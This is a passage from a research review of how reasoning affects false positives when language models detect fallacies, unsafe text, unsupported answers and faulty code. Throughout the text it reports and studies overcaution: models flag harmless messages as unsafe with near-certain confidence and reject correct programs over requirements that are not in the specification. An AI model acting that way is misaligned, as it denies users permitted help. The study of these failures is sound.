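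|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 40% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 55% | 67% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | Yes | 35% | 23% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | No | 48% | 43% |

In both pairs, the reasoning model accepted fewer of the reasonable inferences but also rejected fewer of the absurd ones. The reasoning models seem to have followed formal logic even when it ruled out a reasonable inference or allowed an absurd one. A model that had simply become more suspicious would have rejected more of both. When the two standards agreed that an inference was good, all four reasoning models in the study accepted it every time.

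This is some of the best support for Xu and colleagues' explanation of overanalysis, because it identifies a specific standard that reasoning models apply and everyday arguments often fail. It also suggests a remedy. When Ozeki and colleagues used two short sentences to ask for an "everyday intuitive interpretation", Qwen3-30B Thinking gave the everyday answer in 76% of the cases where the standards conflict, up from 28%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figure rose from 9% to 49%. These are large changes for such a short instruction, though Ozeki and colleagues emphasise that this control is incomplete.

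The everyday labels are less certain than the formal ones. They rest on patterns that logicians and linguists have discussed for decades, but Ozeki and colleagues didn't test the individual examples on people at scale. Some are debatable, such as the inference from "It might be raining" to "It might not be raining". Most of the disputed examples concern what is permitted, required or possible, and none requires a model to weigh evidence for a claim. A model that rejects these inferences could still judge an appeal to an expert sensibly.

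## Switching reasoning on and off in the same model: evidence from other detection tasks

Running the same model with reasoning on and off avoids the differences in size, age and training data that complicate comparisons between different models. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests how well models sort astronomical observations into five classes, left Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its comparison because they are separate models. For Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model, turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points.

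Accuracy alone doesn't show what happens to false positives, and Claude 3.7 was the only model run on SmartyPat-Bench with reasoning both on and off. More detailed evidence comes from two other tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a source doesn't support. Reasoning often reduced false positives on these tasks, but some of those that remained came with near-certain confidence.

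### Two tasks and eleven models

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with and without reasoning on two detection tasks, one with about 14,000 texts and the other with about 15,000. In the safety task, the model classifies a user's request or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. In the hallucination task, the model is given a question, a reference text and an answer, and classifies the answer as supported or unsupported by the text. A false positive is a safe text labelled unsafe or a supported answer labelled unsupported.

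The models fall into three groups, and the researchers switched reasoning on and off differently for each:

- **Five standard models** from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The prompt asked either for reasoning followed by a verdict or for a verdict alone.
- **Three reasoning models:** QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. To turn reasoning off, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its verdict.
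- **Three fine-tuned models:** a Llama 3 8B that the researchers trained on safety examples with written reasoning, and Lynx 8B and 70B, which are Llama models specialised for detecting hallucinations.

To measure confidence, Chegini and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's answer, stopping just before the label, and recorded the probability of each possible label. If "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.8 and "Safe" 0.2, the text's score is 0.8. By default, a model flags every text that scores above 0.5. This score corresponds to the suspicion score in signal detection theory, but here researchers can observe it directly and choose the threshold.

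The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasoning. For the standard models, the two prompts differ slightly in wording and examples. The fine-tuned models learned from examples with written reasoning, so answering without it is less like their training, which could make reasoning look more useful than it is.

### False positives at the default threshold

With reasoning on, the fine-tuned Llama model flagged 15.3% of safe texts and Lynx 8B flagged 17.3% of supported answers. The paper presents these rates as evidence that reasoning models reach high accuracy by over-flagging. But it doesn't give the rates for the same models with reasoning off, so we can't tell whether reasoning raised or lowered the false positive rates.

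For two of the standard models, however, the paper's diagrams show how many texts changed verdict when reasoning was turned on. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Model and task | False-positive rate, off → on | Recall, off → on | d′, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unsafe text | 12.9% → 5.3% | 69.5% → 52.3% | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsupported answers | 2.8% → 14.7% | 34.9% → 59.9% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
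| Qwen2.5 14B, unsafe text | 20.8% → 11.3% | 79.9% → 71.7% | 1.7 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, unsupported answers | 20.9% → 16.2% | 78.4% → 76.5% | 1.6 → 1.7 |

Reasoning lowered both the false-positive rate and recall in three of the four cases. In those three, d′ changed little, so reasoning mostly moved the threshold. With reasoning, Llama 3 8B labeled texts unsafe less often but labeled answers unsupported much more often. Since the shift can go in opposite directions on two tasks in the same model, there is little reason to expect reasoning to make models flag more problems in general.

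Chegini and colleagues use Llama's result on unsafe text to illustrate how reasoning increases accuracy, but Llama's accuracy on this task fell from 80.0% to 77.7% when it reasoned. With reasoning, Llama stopped flagging 705 safe texts and started flagging only 63 others. But it also stopped flagging 998 unsafe texts and started flagging only 45 others.

XSTest, one of the safety datasets, comes close to testing hard negatives, because its designers built it to expose exaggerated caution about harmless requests. On XSTest, reasoning lowered the fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy from 95.7% to 84.8%. The model's false-positive rate was 17.9% with reasoning and can't have been above about 5% without it, since the model then made so few errors of any kind. This is the study's clearest case of reasoning creating false positives on texts that only look bad. But QwQ-32B's accuracy on the same dataset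 rose from 91.0% to 94.8% with reasoning, so the effect may come more from how the researchers trained the Llama model than from reasoning itself.

### Recall when false positives are capped at 1%

Blocking 5% of harmless messages, let alone 15%, would be unacceptable for a service that screens millions of them. Chegini and colleagues therefore also raised each model's threshold until the model flagged at most 1% of the safe texts or supported answers, and counted how many real problems it still caught.

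| Model | Task | Accuracy, off → on | Recall at 1% cap, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Unsafe text | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Unsafe text | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Unsafe text | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| Lynx 8B | Unsupported answers | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Unsupported answers | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% |
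| QwQ-32B | Unsupported answers | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% |
| K2-Think | Unsupported answers | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% |

Reasoning improved accuracy at the default threshold in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but it lowered recall under the 1% cap in all 19, by about one to 26 points.

Reasoning hurts recall less as the cap loosens. With a 5% cap, Lynx 8B caught slightly more unsupported answers with reasoning than without (60.5% against 59.0%), and with a 15% cap it caught clearly more (77.9% against 71.6%). On unsafe text, the fine-tuned Llama model's recall at a 5% cap was still much lower with reasoning (46.0%) than without (62.6%).

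### How accuracy can rise while capped recall falls

The invented example below shows how both results can hold. The same model scores ten texts, half of them unsafe, in two modes. The last column averages the scores from both modes.

| Text | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe A | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Unsafe C | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
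| Unsafe D | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Unsafe E | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Safe F | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Safe G | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Safe H | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Safe I | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Safe J | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the model without reasoning catches A, B and C but wrongly flags F and G, so it gets six of the ten texts right. With reasoning, it catches A to D and wrongly flags only H, so it gets eight right. Reasoning has raised recall and lowered the false-positive rate.

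If no false positives are acceptable, the threshold without reasoning has to rise just above 0.60, the score of text F, and the model still catches A, B and C. With reasoning, the threshold has to rise above 0.98, the score of text H, and the model catches only A. The confident mistake on H leaves three correct verdicts below the threshold. In a set of 1,000 safe texts, a 1% cap allows ten false positives, so a few dozen mistakes made with near-total confidence are enough to push the threshold up to where most of the correct verdicts also lie.

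The d′ values in the earlier table can't show this problem because they are calculated as if scores followed bell curves of equal width. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning gave the distributions heavier tails, with more safe texts at the very top of the scale.

Reasoning can also improve recall under the 1% cap when it produces very few false positives at the default threshold. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged 2.4% of supported answers at the default threshold, and reasoning raised its recall under the cap from 26.6% to 70.6%. On PubMedQA, another medical set, it wrongly flagged 27.6% with reasoning, and reasoning lowered its recall under the cap from 54.0% to 23.6%.

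### Confidence along the reasoning chain

The fine-tuned Llama model's scores showed the same polarisation. With reasoning, most were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for texts it misclassified. Without reasoning, more scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have lower confidence.

To see where the certainty comes from, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token (a word or piece of a word), asked for the verdict and recorded the probability of "Unsafe". In one example, which they label safe, a user asks for the script of a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. For Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, the probability of "Unsafe" starts at 9%. It drops to about zero as the model writes that the request is for a creative and possibly educational project. Around the word "However", it jumps to 65%. It then falls to 10%, climbs above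 90% as the model writes that the topic may attract people who are vulnerable to scams, and ends at 99%.

Another example is the harmless message "Hey, I have a query". The probability of "Unsafe" rises from 0% to 99% as the model writes that the message is too vague to judge and could be a legitimate question "or a precursor to a potentially harmful request". The model flagged the message because of a possible harm that the message didn't rule out, much as Claude 3.7 flagged the advice about flat boards because beginners might need something else.

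Averaged over all the false positives, the probability of the wrong label rose steadily along the chain in every setting the researchers plotted. They conclude that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they include only texts that the model ended up flagging. If the probability started low for one of these texts, it must have risen by the end. A fair test would also follow the safe texts that the model cleared. The verdict counts suggest that in unsafe-text detection the probability often fell for these texts, since Llama 3 8B cleared eleven safe texts for each one it newly flagged.

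The comparison of final scores includes every text, so this selection doesn't affect it, and all eleven models lose recall under the cap. This is strong evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident in some of their errors, even though it turns correct verdicts into wrong ones less often than the examples suggest.

### Combining the two modes

Chegini and colleagues' simplest remedy was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. In the invented example, this lowers text H's score from 0.98 to 0.64, because the model scored it much lower without reasoning. A threshold just above 0.64 then catches four of the five unsafe texts with no false positives, which is better than either mode alone.

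Averaging the scores also worked for detecting unsupported answers. QwQ-32B's average recall under the 1% cap was 51.8% without reasoning, 39.2% with it and 58.0% with the averaged scores. The averaged scores were also slightly more accurate than reasoning alone (86.0% versus 85.8%). For the Qwen model trained on R1's output, recall under the cap rose from 51.3% without reasoning to 55.9%.

Averaging helped less consistently on unsafe text. It gave the best capped recall for three of the five standard models, but by at most about one percentage point. For Qwen2.5 32B, it gave 33.0%, compared with 36.1% with reasoning off.

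Averaging requires the label probabilities, which chat users can't see. Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 is a poor substitute. With QwQ-32B on unsafe text, stated confidence gave an average capped recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, and capped recall was zero on several datasets. Label probabilities from the same prompts gave averages of 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

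A user could instead ask twice, once with reasoning and once without, and accept a flag only if it appears both times. Based on the counts for Qwen2.5 14B on unsupported answers, this would have lowered the false-positive rate from 16.2% with reasoning alone to 12.0%, but also lowered recall from 76.5% to 72.0%. It would have changed little on unsafe text, because the model rarely flagged anything with reasoning that it hadn't also flagged without it.

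Changing the instructions helped somewhat. When Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "Unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain, capped recall with reasoning on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Capped recall was generally still higher without reasoning. Making the model list reasons on both sides before deciding helped less. On one dataset, it raised Llama 3 8B's capped recall from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% without reasoning.

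### Checking code against a specification

In code review, as in fallacy detection, a reviewer can always imagine something wrong. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) reports how models judged whether programs met a written requirement. Every program was correct, so any rejection was a false positive. The table shows how often GPT-4o rejected correct programs from three collections under five prompts.

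| What the prompt asks for | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 47.6% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 78.0% | 61.8% | 50.0% |
| Verdict, then explanation and a corrected program | 89.0% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| List of what the program must do, then verdict | 28.0% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Comparison of required and actual behaviour, then verdict | 14.6% | 31.1% | 10.0% |

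Jin and Chen interpret the rise in the second and third rows as a failure of step-by-step reasoning. But in those rows the model gives its verdict before its explanation, so it hadn't written any reasoning when it decided. A request to explain and repair the fault probably works more like the SmartyPat prompt, by implying that there is a fault. In the last two rows, where the model analyses the program first, false positives mostly fall. Across the three models in the study, analysing first reduced false rejections in 14 of 18 comparisons and increased them in three.

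These two prompts also tell the model what to compare and don't ask for a fix, so the improvement doesn't come from reasoning alone. The test included no faulty programs, so it can't show whether the models became better judges or just more lenient.

A follow-up, Jin and Chen's (2026) *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, did include faulty programs, but it used only the prompts that put the verdict first. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix raised its false rejections on MBPP from 184 to 451 and reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to about zero. This looks like a much stricter threshold for accepting programs. However, asking for an explanation made Mistral Small reject fewer correct programs on all three collections.

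When models rejected correct code, 48% of their explanations were claims of a logic error, often with no input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the specification. To catch such mistakes, Jin and Chen ran the original program and the model's proposed fix on the same tests. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. This cut GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2% and let through only 1.8% of the faulty programs.

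### Checking facts with reasoning on and off

Other experiments that switch reasoning on and off also give mixed results. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on finding hallucinations in text. On one of its two datasets, reasoning raised recall and made the models less likely to answer that they were uncertain. On the other, it helped them locate false passages more accurately. The paper also describes cases in which checking dates, places and affiliations one by one prevented a false positive, but it doesn't report an overall false-positive rate for either mode.

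*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much sources swayed three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. In both settings, sources with impossible statistics influenced each model almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones. The models largely disregarded sources with specious methods, but they did so without reasoning too. Evidently, a long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model checks the part of a text that is wrong.

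Open-ended questions show how often reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one, though they can't produce false positives in the sense used here. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that reasoning corrected 12.3% of trivia answers and turned 5.4% from right to wrong. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning reduced false answers from Grok-3 mini but increased them for some other models.

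### Longer reasoning and distracting material

Switching reasoning on and off doesn't test whether a long chain of reasoning is worse than a short one. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by varying the length of reasoning on very easy questions padded with irrelevant material. In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange and the task is to count your fruits, so the answer is always two. The padding is some statements about probability.

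Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. It fell to about 80% when the distraction was snippets of Python code. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable, and it did better with more reasoning on the Python version. The models often considered the simple answer partway through, then went back to the irrelevant details. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy in this way on standard arithmetic tests.

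The researchers set different reasoning budgets for Claude, including none, so the extra reasoning is a plausible cause of the errors. They also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. But the researchers didn't control these lengths, and R1 may have written more because it was already confused. When they set R1's budget, the steep decline didn't appear.

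The same caution applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which also ranked sampled answers by length. Without distracting material, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With passages that looked relevant but weren't, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested.

### From unsafe text and faulty code to fallacies

Deciding whether a source supports an answer is closer to fallacy detection than the safety task is, because in both a model must detect conclusions that go further than the material behind them. But Chegini and colleagues' prompt states the standard: an answer fails if it contradicts the source or adds anything to it. That standard would reject many good everyday arguments, such as the one about the late bus, because their conclusions add something to their premises.

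The overconfidence is more likely to carry over to fallacy detection than any particular change in the false-positive rate. It appeared in both tasks and all eleven models, whereas the false-positive rate went up or down depending on the task. A model can also easily find something in an argument to prompt a thought that begins with "However", such as an unstated assumption or a possible exception. If the overconfidence does carry over, a reasoning model's certainty that an argument is fallacious would be a poor guide to whether the model is right.

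How much this matters depends on how many false positives a user will accept. The models on SmartyPat-Bench flagged roughly 14% to 37% of sound sentences, far above a 1% cap. With a 15% cap on unsupported answers, eight of the ten models caught more with reasoning than without. Someone who wants a list of possible weaknesses in a draft may therefore be better off with reasoning on, while a publisher who wants to label only clear fallacies might do better with direct answers or an average of the two. Neither could settle a doubtful flag as Jin and Chen did, because an argument can't be run to see if it fails.

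The syllogism experiments used the same switch on actual arguments. Reasoning mostly reduced false positives there, but only for judgements of validity. An equivalent test for fallacies would use everyday arguments, including sound ones that resemble fallacies, and record the label probabilities with reasoning on and off. Singh and colleagues' hard negatives and an open model such as Qwen3 would be enough to run this test.

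## Why longer reasoning might produce false positives

Longer reasoning could produce false positives in several ways. A model might check for so many fallacies that one eventually seems to fit, or expect everyday arguments to be logically airtight. It might add a bad premise that the writer never intended, or defend a hasty first impression. Its training might also have rewarded finding faults. Experiments can distinguish these explanations because their predictions differ, but most of the evidence comes from tasks other than fallacy detection.

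### Many fallacies to check

The SmartyPat prompt defined fourteen fallacies. Suppose a model checks a sound sentence against each of them, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a match. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. Small differences in the error rate per check therefore produce large differences in the false-positive rate. An error rate of 1.1% would produce DeepSeek V3's false-positive rate of about 14%, and 3% would produce R1's 35%.

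This could affect reasoning models more because they have room to go through the list one fallacy at a time. In the Italian shared task, the entry that wrote an analysis of every possible fallacy reported too many.

But the checks are unlikely to be independent, since one model makes them all on the same text and the definitions overlap. A model that finds a piece of advice too general could call it an accident fallacy or a false premise, and both errors would come from the same objection. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled twenty answers to each question from the same model. On many of the questions where the majority answer was wrong, all the wrong samples gave the same answer. They repeated one question rather than checking for different fallacies, but their results show that a model's errors can be strongly correlated.

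Varying the length of the list would test this explanation. The table shows the expected false-positive rate if each check has a 2% error rate.

| Fallacies on the list | Independent checks | Checks that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% |
| 7 | 13% | 2% |
| 14 | 25% | 2% |
| 28 | 43% | 2% |

The researchers would need to choose the fallacies for each list at random, so that broad ones such as false premise don't appear mainly on the long lists. They would also need to run the same model with reasoning on and off. If reasoning produces extra false positives because the lists are long, the gap in false positives between the two modes should grow as the list gets longer and nearly disappear when the list has only one fallacy.

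A list of fallacies in the prompt can't fully explain the false positives, because Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of Singh's sound arguments when the prompt contained no list and the model wrote no reasoning.

### Holding everyday arguments to a deductive standard

Claude 3.7 objected that the advice "If you are a beginner, it is best to begin with a flat board" was too general. Most readers would take this advice as a rule with exceptions. If Ana is a beginner, the advice gives her a good reason to choose a flat board. If her instructor recommends another kind because of an old injury, she can change her mind without deciding the advice was bad. On a deductive reading, the advice covers every beginner, so Ana's case would prove it false.

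Xu and colleagues define the accident fallacy in a way that separates these two readings. Their Prolog rule requires an instruction, a reasonable interpretation of it and an unreasonable one. In their example, the instruction on a shampoo bottle is to lather, rinse and repeat. The reasonable interpretation is to wash once or twice. A reader who takes the instruction too literally and concludes that one must keep washing forever commits the fallacy. By this definition, the flat-board sentence isn't a fallacy either, because it only states a rule and the model supplied the unreasonable interpretation.

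Walton's treatment of expert opinion applies a more relaxed standard. In *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, Godden and Walton (2007) call such arguments presumptive, meaning that they shift the burden of proof to anyone who objects. A critical question can shift it back. Gordon and Walton describe two theories of when this happens. In the first, the argument fails unless its proponent answers the question. In the second, the critic must also give some support for the question. They find that each theory suits some questions better. For example, someone who cites an expert should probably be able to name the expert's field, but a critic who suggests that the expert took a bribe should have some evidence.

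A model that applied the first theory to every question would flag almost everything, because a short text can't answer every possible question in advance. Longer reasoning would make this worse by giving the model time to think of more questions. Godden and Walton quote a reply from the philosopher J. Anthony Blair, who says that someone who accepts the premises of a strong presumptive argument but refuses its conclusion, without pointing to an exception, is assuming with no evidence that one exists.

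Real arguments seldom match textbook fallacies closely enough to be judged by their form alone. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, call this problem the Fallacy Fork. Take the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first. An argument that claims this conclusion is certain is plainly invalid, but hardly anyone argues that way. Many people claim only that the cause is plausible, often with good reason. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating mushrooms can sensibly suspect the mushrooms. Someone who recovers from a cold three days after taking a homeopathic pill has much weaker grounds for crediting the pill, although the two arguments have the same form.

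The difference is one of degree, as Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007. Boudry and colleagues cite them for the point that formally identical arguments can vary in strength with the probabilities involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance the mushrooms were poisonous, and that poisonous ones cause nausea 80% of the time. If other causes would produce nausea on only 2% of such evenings, the probability that the mushrooms were poisonous rises to 68%:

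(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.68

If the diner is on a bumpy flight and would have a 40% chance of nausea anyway, the probability rises only to about 10%. A yes/no verdict requires a cutoff between strong and weak arguments. A deductive standard sets that cutoff at 100%, so both arguments fail.

If reasoning models demand strict validity, they should accept valid arguments and reject reasonable ones that aren't valid. The reasoning models in Ozeki and colleagues' study tended to do this. However, this standard can't explain why Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking rejected 57% of valid syllogisms.

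### Are fallacy labels still worth using?

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes Boudry's account of trying an exercise intended for students and finding few clear fallacies in real life. He came to doubt the value of hunting for fallacies, and concluded that students who have to find them but can't will "lower the bar" and expand the definition. A model whose prompt describes the texts it is given as faulty is in a similar position.

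Aikin (2016), in *A (Modest) Defense of Fallacy Theory*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks the labels are useful for challenging an argument. Calling something a hasty generalisation invites the other person to produce more evidence or clarify the claim. Aikin compares fallacies to moral categories such as negligence, which covers very different acts that share a failing. He concedes that students who learn only about fallacies go home and accuse their relatives of ad hominem attacks.

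On this view, a model's flag is a request for a better defence. Even a mistaken flag can be useful if the writer can reply, which a benchmark does not allow.

*Two-Tier Fallacy Theory* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2025) suggests keeping the fallacy labels but changing how critics apply them. A critic first identifies the type of argument in neutral terms, then evaluates it, and calls it fallacious only if it fails the evaluation. This would address the mistake that Singh and colleagues found in their classifier, which recognised appeals to authority but couldn't tell good ones from bad. It might also help a reasoning model, but only if the model evaluates the argument by a sensible standard.

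### Adding a premise and then attacking it

Boudry and colleagues give the example "feeding vegetables to a cat is bad, because it's not natural." This looks like the fallacy of assuming that whatever is natural is good. A critic can make the argument fallacious by adding the premise that everything unnatural is bad, which glasses and vaccines disprove. But the speaker more likely means that cats are carnivores whose bodies are poorly suited to digesting vegetables, and with that premise the argument is reasonable.

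Almost all good everyday arguments leave premises unstated, so any critic has to fill some in. Godden and Walton advise treating the reconstruction as a hypothesis and checking it against the text, its context and what is known of the situation. If there is evidence that the speaker would reject a premise, the critic should consider whether they were making a different argument. A model given one isolated sentence has little to check its reconstruction against, and more reasoning doesn't give it more context.

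If this explanation is right, spelling out the sensible premises should make many false positives disappear. A model that flags the short version of the cat argument but accepts the longer one may have reconstructed the short one uncharitably. If it flags both, it is more likely applying a deductive standard, because the longer argument still doesn't guarantee its conclusion. If uncharitable reconstruction is the cause, the model's explanations should also mention premises that aren't in the text. Similarly, models reviewing code sometimes reject correct programs over requirements that aren't in the specification.

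People studying human reasoning may have made the same mistake. In a well-known experiment, psychologists described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. But if they took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't active in the movement, their answer was reasonable. Boudry and colleagues report that the fallacy seemed to disappear in versions of the experiment that ruled out such readings.

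### Defending a first impression

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines it in a model as amplifying what the prompt presupposes, and the bias that Xu and colleagues suspected fits this definition. A model could also form a first impression that an argument is bad, then use its reasoning to defend that impression. A neutral prompt would reduce the first kind of bias but not necessarily the second.

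Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the second kind. They estimated a model's initial belief from the probability it gave each answer without reasoning, then had it reason before answering. On commonsense questions, Mistral 7B usually kept answers it was initially confident in, right or wrong. In those cases its reasoning explained the preferred answer and gave fewer arguments against the alternatives. The models were small and hadn't been trained to reason at length, and the evidence is correlational. The reasoning was also shorter when the initial belief was strong, so this pattern doesn't readily explain errors caused by long reasoning.

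Shen and Yao compared answers before and after full reasoning. Qwen3-8B repeated between 26% and 62% of its initially wrong answers, depending on the test, though some of these repeated errors could reflect missing knowledge instead of bias. In another experiment, they asked the model to choose between its earlier and later answers in cases where its answer had changed partway through its reasoning. It chose the later one more than 95% of the time, and it almost never chose the earlier one when only that one was right. If long reasoning has led a model to see a fallacy that is not there, asking the same model to review the decision may therefore not help.

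*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that over 90% of the rechecks in long reasoning chains confirmed the previous answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. However, the confirmed answers include correct ones, which the model was right to keep.

Two experiments that switched reasoning on and off had mixed results. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested models on rules with exceptions, using invented words so that the models couldn't rely on facts they already knew. As new information arrived, each model had to keep or revise its conclusion. The paper measured bias as accuracy on updates that supported the model's current conclusion minus accuracy on updates that defeated it. On chains of default rules, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points without reasoning and only 1 point with it. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points. It recognised 95% of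 the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, yet revised its answer after only 20% of them.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the model sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule. The model guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers and learns whether they follow the rule. A test is confirming if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess and disconfirming if they don't.

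| Model | Disconfirming tests per confirming test, reasoning off → on | Games in which it found the rule, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.15 | 6% → 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 → 0.19 | 23% → 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 → 0.14 | 33% → 41% |

With reasoning on, all three models made proportionally fewer attempts to disprove their guesses but found the rule more often, so seeking confirmation more often doesn't have to produce worse results. Still, when Qwen3-32B was prompted to try numbers with opposite properties, its success rate with reasoning rose from 41% to 61%. The equivalent for fallacy detection would be to ask for the best case that the argument is sound, although asking for reasons on both sides helped only a little in Chegini and colleagues' safety tests.

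In fallacy detection, defending a first impression would produce a false positive only when that impression was "fallacious", because a model that first judged an argument sound would tend to keep that view. Most of the sound texts that a model flags with reasoning should therefore be ones it also flags without reasoning. At least one earlier result doesn't fit this prediction. Llama 3 8B's false-positive rate on answers supported by a source rose from 2.8% to 14.7% with reasoning, so at least four-fifths of the answers it wrongly flagged with reasoning had passed when it answered directly. In those cases, the model seems to have moved toward flagging the answer as it reasoned, as in Chegini and colleagues' examples of confidence rising along the chain.

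### Training that rewards finding faults

Reinforcement learning could train a model to flag too many texts if most of its training examples were fallacious. Suppose a model earns a point for each correct verdict. If half the training texts are fallacious, it does best by flagging a text whenever its features are more common in fallacious texts than in sound ones. If 90% are fallacious, it should flag a text even when its features are eight times as common in sound texts, because there are nine times as many fallacious ones. A model that applied the same threshold to ordinary writing would produce many false positives.

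It is unknown whether this happened to any of the models tested on fallacies. The published account of DeepSeek-R1's training describes rewards for correct answers and for helpful, harmless behaviour, which don't obviously favour finding faults. R1's false-positive rate was higher than V3's, which is consistent with such an effect but could have other causes.

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* notes that models trained on human ratings often go along with users' beliefs, even false ones. Such a model might agree that an argument is flawed because the question seems to imply it. But developers train non-reasoning models on human ratings too, so this doesn't by itself explain a difference between them and reasoning models.

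A direct test would be to train two copies of one model to criticise arguments, one mostly on faulty arguments and the other on an even mix of faulty and sound ones. If training incentives matter, the first copy should wrongly flag more of the sound arguments. Running both copies with reasoning on and off would show whether the effect depends on reasoning.

### How reasoning could clear a sound argument

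Longer reasoning gives a model time to invent an objection, but also to find a charitable reading. A model that answers immediately may call the cat argument fallacious because it contains the word "natural". A model that reasons first can recall that cats are carnivores, see that this supplies the missing premise, and accept the argument. In the flat-board case, it can notice that advice normally allows exceptions.

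Reasoning often has this kind of effect when models judge syllogisms or screen for unsafe text. Qwen3-32B's improvement in *DERELAB* is especially relevant because the task required the model to use rules with exceptions. However, none of these tasks required the model to supply an unstated premise.

If charity is the main effect, reasoning should help most with hard negatives, such as a sound appeal to an expert. It should help more when the text includes context, such as the fact that Maria Lind studies glaciers.

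Charity can also go too far, because almost any bad argument becomes acceptable if the reader adds enough to it. If the text says that Lind hosts a talk show, a model could assume that she used to be a glaciologist. A model that often did this would have fewer false positives but miss more fallacies. Godden and Walton's advice to check a reconstruction against the evidence applies equally to generous and hostile readings.

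### Can the written reasoning show which explanation is right?

A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its verdict, so counting how often that reasoning applies too strict a standard or adds a premise may not explain the false positives. Claude 3.7's criticism of the flat-board advice is a clear example, because the SmartyPat prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation.

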